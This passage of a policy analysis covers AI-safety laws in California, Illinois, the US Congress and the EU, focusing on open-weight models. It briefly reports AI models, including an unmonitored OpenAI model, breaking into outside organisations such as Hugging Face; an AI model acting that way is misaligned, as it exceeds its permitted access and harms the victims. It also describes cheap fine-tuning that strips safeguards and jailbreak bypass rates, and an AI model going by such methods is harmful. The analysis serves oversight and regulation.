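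The American laws avoid the EU's dispute over unreleased models. A company is a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, and the reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use. A loss of control that injures someone is therefore reportable even if the model is never released.

### SB 53's first year

Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported in California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official page for these summaries, lists none so far.

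The first summary may contain very little. Several AI models broke into outside organisations in 2026, but a break-in without injuries or enormous damage usually falls outside the definition. So if the state reports no incidents for the year, that will be weak evidence that the models were safe. If it reports only one or two, it may have to omit most details to keep the developers anonymous.

Outsiders can learn more from published frameworks and transparency reports. SB 53's preamble notes that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law prevents a large developer from withdrawing its framework or weakening it without disclosing the change. For example, if OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, it must publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

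The lack of monitoring on the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face would violate California's SB 53 if OpenAI's framework had promised such monitoring for that model. If the framework described monitoring only in general terms, a violation would be hard to prove. Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, so a researcher who finds a company departing from its framework can publish the finding or alert the state, but cannot sue under this law.

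Employees are better placed to notice such gaps. Starting on 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual anonymised summary of reports from covered employees.

### Illinois's independent audits

A large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work, and compares it with the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

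The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. This gives the auditor plenty to test:

| A developer's promise | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| "We assess every frontier model before extensive internal use" | Compare computing records with the list of assessments, and look for models that staff used before their assessment |
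| "We stop a release if a model exceeds our risk limit" | Compare raw test scores with the limit and the dated release decision |
| "Only approved staff can reach unreleased weights" | Compare access logs with the list of approved staff, including people who have left |
| "Outside experts test our safeguards" | Read their contracts and full reports, and check that the public summary describes the findings fairly |

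The auditor can check whether staff followed the developer's procedure for identifying and responding to incidents, because the framework must explain that procedure. The audit does not directly cover a missed 72-hour reporting deadline, because incident reporting is in Section 15.

The auditor must be able to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could confirm that a test took place and that the developer reported the score correctly, but might be unable to repeat the test because the Act does not expressly grant access to the model itself. The auditor also has no duty to judge whether the developer's risk limit is safe.

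Under the Act's basic independence rules, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and does not have to change auditors after a few years. An auditor that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient, and it is unclear whether that income counts as a financial interest.

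The audit report states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, and any access it requests is subject to redactions too. If a developer removed the description of a serious failure as a trade secret, the attorney general might know too little to challenge the redaction. The AI Office is better informed because it receives a nearly unredacted Model Report under the Code.

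The first audits will also cover only a short period, because Illinois's framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the later start gives auditors about a year and a half to build the expertise they need. Developers can also prepare by having an outsider check their California framework in 2027, while audits are still voluntary and they can fix problems privately.

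### Federal proposals

Congress may add federal requirements to the state ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which had become law as of 4 December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties.

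None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer has little reason to delay preparing for the New York and Illinois laws in the hope that Congress will replace them. All three state laws do let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois will recognise a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits comparable to those the state requires.

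## Applying the duties to models with openly released weights

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, run the model on their own machines, change it and pass it on. The AI Act frees some developers of such models from paperwork, but only if the release is open-source in the Act's sense, and many open-weight releases are not. Most of the Act's other duties are designed for a provider that still controls the model, and the provider loses that control once the weights are public.

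### Which releases count as open-source

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the licence must give everyone four rights:

- **Access:** anyone can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety reasons, but may not unfairly discriminate against them, for example by country of origin.
- **Use:** the provider does not use its intellectual property rights to restrict or charge for use of the model.
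- **Modification:** anyone can change the model.
- **Distribution:** anyone can pass on the original or a modified version.

The licence may require people to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also rule out uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out certain users. A licence fails the test if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or requires either a further licence above a certain number of users or a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

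The provider may not make money from access to the model, and the Commission considers more than the price of the download. A release does not qualify if users must buy support before the model will work, or if the only copy is on a website that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Collecting personal data from users also counts as charging them, unless the provider needs the data strictly for the model's security. Optional paid support and premium versions are allowed.

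The provider must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information covers at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product.

A provider that meets all these conditions does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for downstream firms. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint an EU representative under Article 54. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, because others can learn little from the weights about what the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.

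The European Commission's FAQ confirms that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The exemption exists partly because an open release is already transparent. Published weights can partly replace a document that describes them, but they don't show that anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities or made it safer.

These three invented releases show how the test works. All three developers are outside the EU:

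| Release | Training compute (6ND) | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Users must credit the developer; paid support is optional | Exempt; needs only the copyright policy and training-data summary |
| Birch, 30 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Free, but large hosting companies need a separate agreement | Not open-source; all four Article 53 duties and an EU representative |
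| Cedar, 60 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP | Same as Alder | Presumed to have systemic risk; all eight duties, notification and an EU representative |

Birch's developer could gain the exemption by dropping the clause about hosting companies. Cedar's developer could only contest the classification.

### Two real licences

Birch's licence resembles that of Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2026. Under a clause quoted by Willison (2026), a company that sells access to models, and whose group has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. This requirement fails the Commission's test. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 only required very large products to display the model's name, which is closer to the credit the guidelines allow. Willison notes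 that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and does not claim it is open-source.

K3's licence may make no difference, because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, its training compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP even if only 83 billion parameters, 3% of the total, were active.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), is harder to classify. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it has 320 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The model would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 5.2 trillion training tokens if training used every parameter for every token, or after about 52 trillion if it used only a tenth of them.

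In the second case, GLM-5.3 could be in the lower tier, where Z.ai would have just two duties. Yet it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had assessed by September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), cites this finding. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk.

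### Testing for what strangers will do to the model

A closed model's safeguards include refusals learned in training and separate filters that check requests and answers. People who download a model don't get the filters, and they can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with roughly a hundred training examples. A November 2026 report from the US House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

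A refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk from an open-weight model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, it measured how well the model's safeguards resisted prompts designed to bypass them, but noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well those safeguards perform in tests.

The Code of Practice, in measures drafted by Samwald and colleagues, already requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, in light of how the company distributes the model. Testers must match the abilities of potential misusers, who for an open release include anyone who can afford to fine-tune the model. A signatory that tested only the version it published would not meet this requirement.

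*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends assessing the whole range of variants that others could make by fine-tuning the model, merging it with another, editing its parameters or implanting a backdoor. It treats worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release, and calls for auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

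Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it tested how capable an attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity by fine-tuning it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

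The researchers found that the maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the High tier for both fields in the company's Preparedness Framework. It increased the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models slightly, if at all.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) treats whether an attacker could bring the model to the High tier separately from how its biological capabilities compare with those of other open-weight models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either biological and chemical risk or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with the company's own advanced training tools. On most biological tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

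The test is persuasive because few criminals could train a model as well as OpenAI can. But it used the methods available in August 2025, and people will be able to apply better ones to the same weights for years. It also covered only two of the four risks the Code now specifies.

Comparing a model with existing open-weight models can also miss increases that add up over several releases. If ten successive releases each raise the success rate on a dangerous task by three percentage points, each increase is small, but the total is 30 points. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High tier prevents this, so a developer should use the comparison only in addition to such a limit.

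Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model reported to have been tested with fine-tuning attacks before release, and found little infrastructure for running such tests. Most research on tampering covers only fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that it is unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

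Governments have begun to test models shortly before their weights are released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In 41 tasks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average.

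K3 succeeded at none of the 41 tasks, which gives a 95% upper bound of 7% on its success rate for similar tasks. The institutes reported no results for fine-tuned versions, so a malicious user who fine-tunes the model might achieve more than these results suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work even without fine-tuning.

### Monitoring and incidents without usage logs

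A provider that runs a model on its own servers can check the logs for signs of misuse. When others run the model, they hold any logs. Organisations running GLM-5.2 locally must handle logging, monitoring and access control themselves, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, but a criminal has no reason to do so.

Some of the Code's monitoring methods still work for an open-weight model. The provider can watch software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of its model, offer anonymous reporting channels, and reward people who find flaws. If it also offers the model through its own app or API, it must monitor that service, which gives it at least a partial view of how people use the model.

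An open release makes one monitoring duty easier to meet. The Code requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, and a public download can satisfy this requirement. If the provider has not published the version with the fewest safeguards, it must still arrange access to that version.

Incident reports are harder to complete. The provider is supposed to explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harm and the safeguards that failed, but it may have to write that it does not know. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A provider in DeepSeek's position would probably learn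 of its model's involvement from the press or the police.

Reporting deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a provider that nobody contacts may never have to report. The committee also warns that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so even the victims of an attack may not know which developer to contact. A watermark in the model's output, or a test that recognises copies of the model by their behaviour, could help investigators identify it, but someone who modifies the model may be able to remove the watermark or change the behaviour.

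### Theft and recall after release

The Code's security duty applies in full to a model until its weights become public, and then ends because anyone can download them. A thief who copied GLM-5.3 during the two weeks when Z.ai held back the weights would have defeated the purpose of the delay. Versions that the developer never publishes still need protection, such as the maliciously trained copies of gpt-oss that OpenAI did not release.

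An open release can also end other companies' security duties. The Code exempts a model from these duties if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. The Code doesn't specify how to treat a model that is weaker overall but better at biology. The careful approach is to compare the models on each risk separately and keep the security protections if the closed model is better on any of them.

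If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its provider can change it for every user at once or withdraw it. The provider of an open-weight model can remove its own download page, ask other websites to do the same, publish a repaired version and warn users. None of this removes existing copies, and criminals can keep using the old version. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it on request, ten people still have it, and any of them can upload it again.

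The provider of an open-weight model cannot count on correcting a mistake after release, so the Code's safety margin must allow for everything others might add to the model during the years they can still run it.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, a safeguard that a downloader cannot simply switch off. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological hazards from a model's pre-training data. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing abilities through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pre-training. The best methods for making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

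Moonshot later tried filtering for cyberattacks. It removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgraded version of K3, and tested the model's ability to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results from Moonshot's in-house test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
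| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%, but they undid only a sixth of the 57 points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3. The released model is still far better at hacking than K3, whose weights were already public.

Filtering probably works better for biology than for cyberattacks because much of the danger in biology lies in specialised facts. Exploiting software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it may have learned about cyberattacks before the filtering. The scores don't show how much of the lost skill fine-tuning would restore, or how well the model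 would do with access to hacking manuals from the web.

Filtering is therefore useful but cannot justify a release by itself. A provider that relies on it under the Code should test the filtered model again after adversarial fine-tuning and with access to a search tool.

### Releasing the weights in stages

The Code's examples of safeguards include withholding the weights at first. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation.

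The delay did not produce strong safeguards. In simulated tests after the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a commercial interest in this comparison.

Two weeks is also only ten business days, half the period the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Moonshot left eleven days between K3's launch and the planned release of its weights. If a developer launched a model through an API and waited at least 20 business days before releasing the weights, outside testers would have a realistic chance to find problems, but this would help only if the developer were prepared to cancel the release.

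Staged release can also give defenders time to repair software before criminals have an equally capable model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This head start may last only a few months. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed Claude model from February.

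### Working with hosting companies

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, because the largest models need expensive hardware. The weights of Moonshot's K3 take up 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes at least 20 H100s. Willison found seven hosting companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights.

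Companies that host an open-weight model can do some of what the original provider no longer can, such as keeping logs, blocking abusive customers and replacing a faulty version. The provider could make these measures a condition of its licence for hosts and require hosts to report suspected incidents within a day. It could also agree on a reporting channel for download platforms such as Hugging Face to pass on warnings about dangerous modified copies.

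There is little evidence yet on how well such arrangements work. The K3 licence shows that a developer can place conditions on large hosts, but the clause Willison quotes sets a commercial condition, not a safety one. A lower-tier provider that places conditions on hosts may lose its open-source exemption unless they are proportionate safety restrictions. An upper-tier provider has no exemption to lose, so the Act gives it no reason to avoid such conditions.

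Conditions on hosts work best for very large models. If GLM-5.3 were stored as compactly as K3, it would take up about 180 gigabytes and fit on three H100 chips. A criminal group could rent or buy those chips, and it would also ignore the licence.

### Who is responsible for a modified copy

Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, one training pass over a hundred examples of 1,000 tokens each uses about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or roughly one fifty-millionth of the threshold.

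A person who publishes an "uncensored" copy of a model appears to have none of a provider's duties. The Commission could challenge this, because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative and removing the safeguards from a model that can write exploits could greatly change its systemic risk. But many people who publish such copies are anonymous or outside the EU, and the copy would remain available even after a fine.

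The original provider is thus mainly responsible for small modifications. The guidelines make modifiers whose changes exceed the threshold responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the cheap removal of safeguards.

**A company that builds an open-weight model into a product** is normally the provider of the product, not the model. It must meet the rules for AI systems, which include separate transparency duties. Huxiu stresses that open-source models are not exempt from the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. If the model's developer is exempt, the company has no right under Article 53 to further information about the model. Before choosing the model, it should check whether the published description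 is enough to meet its own duties.

If a developer's licence excludes the EU, any company that still sells a product containing the model there takes on the provider's duties. The company would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption, because a licence that bars use in the EU restricts use and distribution. It would have to write a training-data summary for a model it did not train and, if the model had systemic risk, evaluate the model and report incidents. It would probably also be breaking the licence. Few companies could meet these duties without the developer's help, so most should choose another model or ask for a different licence.

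The exclusion must be clear and unequivocal, but the guidelines don't specify how to achieve this for a public download. One sentence in the licence may not be enough if people in the EU can still download the model. A careful developer would also block downloads from the EU and refuse permission to firms that want to sell products there.

A developer outside the EU does not need a representative under the Act if its model is open-source and has no systemic risk. Any other developer outside the EU breaches the Act if it places a model on the EU market without one. The Commission can fine the developer, but may have difficulty collecting the fine if the developer has no assets or sales in the EU. The Commission can also request that a model be withdrawn, but that request goes to the provider, not to everyone who holds a copy.

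European companies that use the model would then bear much of the practical risk. Huxiu reports that European firms are adopting Chinese open-weight models partly to save money, and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into industrial software. Such a company could make its contract conditional on the developer appointing a representative and publishing a training-data summary. Huxiu also wrongly equates the 10^25 threshold with about 70 billion parameters, since compute depends equally on the number of training tokens.

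### Open releases under the American laws

The laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no exemption for open-source models, so an open-weight developer has the same duties as a closed one with the same training compute and revenue.

Some of the duties suit open models better than the EU's do. The developer publishes its framework and transparency report, so people who download the model can read them. The security part of the framework covers unreleased weights, so developers have no pointless duty to protect weights that are already public. But as in Europe, a developer that cannot see how people use its model will learn of few incidents to report.

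The state laws also have no one-third threshold for modifiers. They count the compute used for fine-tuning together with that of the original training run. On a literal reading, a start-up that slightly fine-tunes a downloaded model trained with more than 10^26 operations might therefore become a frontier developer and have to report incidents, though it would not face civil penalties.

At the federal level, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. *MAIAM* notes that the agency also recommended building the capacity to monitor open models and respond as they became more capable.

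### The case for lighter duties

Supporters of open models want to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Researchers and businesses can run these models locally, retrain and combine them, and usually pay less. The experiments that removed Llama 2's safeguards were also possible because Meta had published the weights.

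Nobody can recall a model with openly released weights, which is an advantage for some users. In June 2026, US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide, Huxiu reports, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that such a sudden cut-off could harm European customers. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers does not face this risk. It can also use the model to look for security flaws without sending confidential records to an outside provider.

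*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a law restricting only the distribution of weights would not address the real problem, which is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Researchers have also removed safeguards from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the fine-tuning service that the company sold to customers.

Supporters of open models also point out that predicted disasters have not happened. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert argues that this weakens the case for banning open models.

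### The case for stricter duties

Those who favour stricter duties point out that a developer cannot take back a release. Anthropic can screen requests to its closed models and shut down an abusive account, but nobody can do either for a downloaded copy. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore favours more caution about open releases. The *Singapore Consensus* says open weights have benefits as well as risks, but warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

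Fasano and colleagues base their warning on GLM-5.3's abilities. Blanco reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and about five months later anyone could download a model of similar strength. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

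*MAIAM* responds to the argument about closed models' fine-tuning services. It agrees that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from both open and closed models, but finds that this is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, refuse a customer or close the service.

The lack of known attacks is encouraging but weak evidence. A month is a short time, and without usage logs, investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The breaches in South Korea suggest that criminals do use open-weight models, although the attacker might have managed without one. The 2024 federal conclusion also predates models that can build complete exploits by themselves.

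The case for openness supports the exemption for small models, where documents for the authorities would add little to what anyone can inspect. It does not support less testing of the most capable open models. Their weights cannot be recalled once released, which is a strong reason to test them more thoroughly before release than closed models of the same ability. If a model like GLM-5.3 is below the Act's compute threshold, its developer can publish it without any of the upper-tier tests. The Commission can designate such a model afterwards, but by then people will already have copies. To be useful, designation would have to come between the API launch and the release of the weights, which were eleven days apart for Kimi K3.
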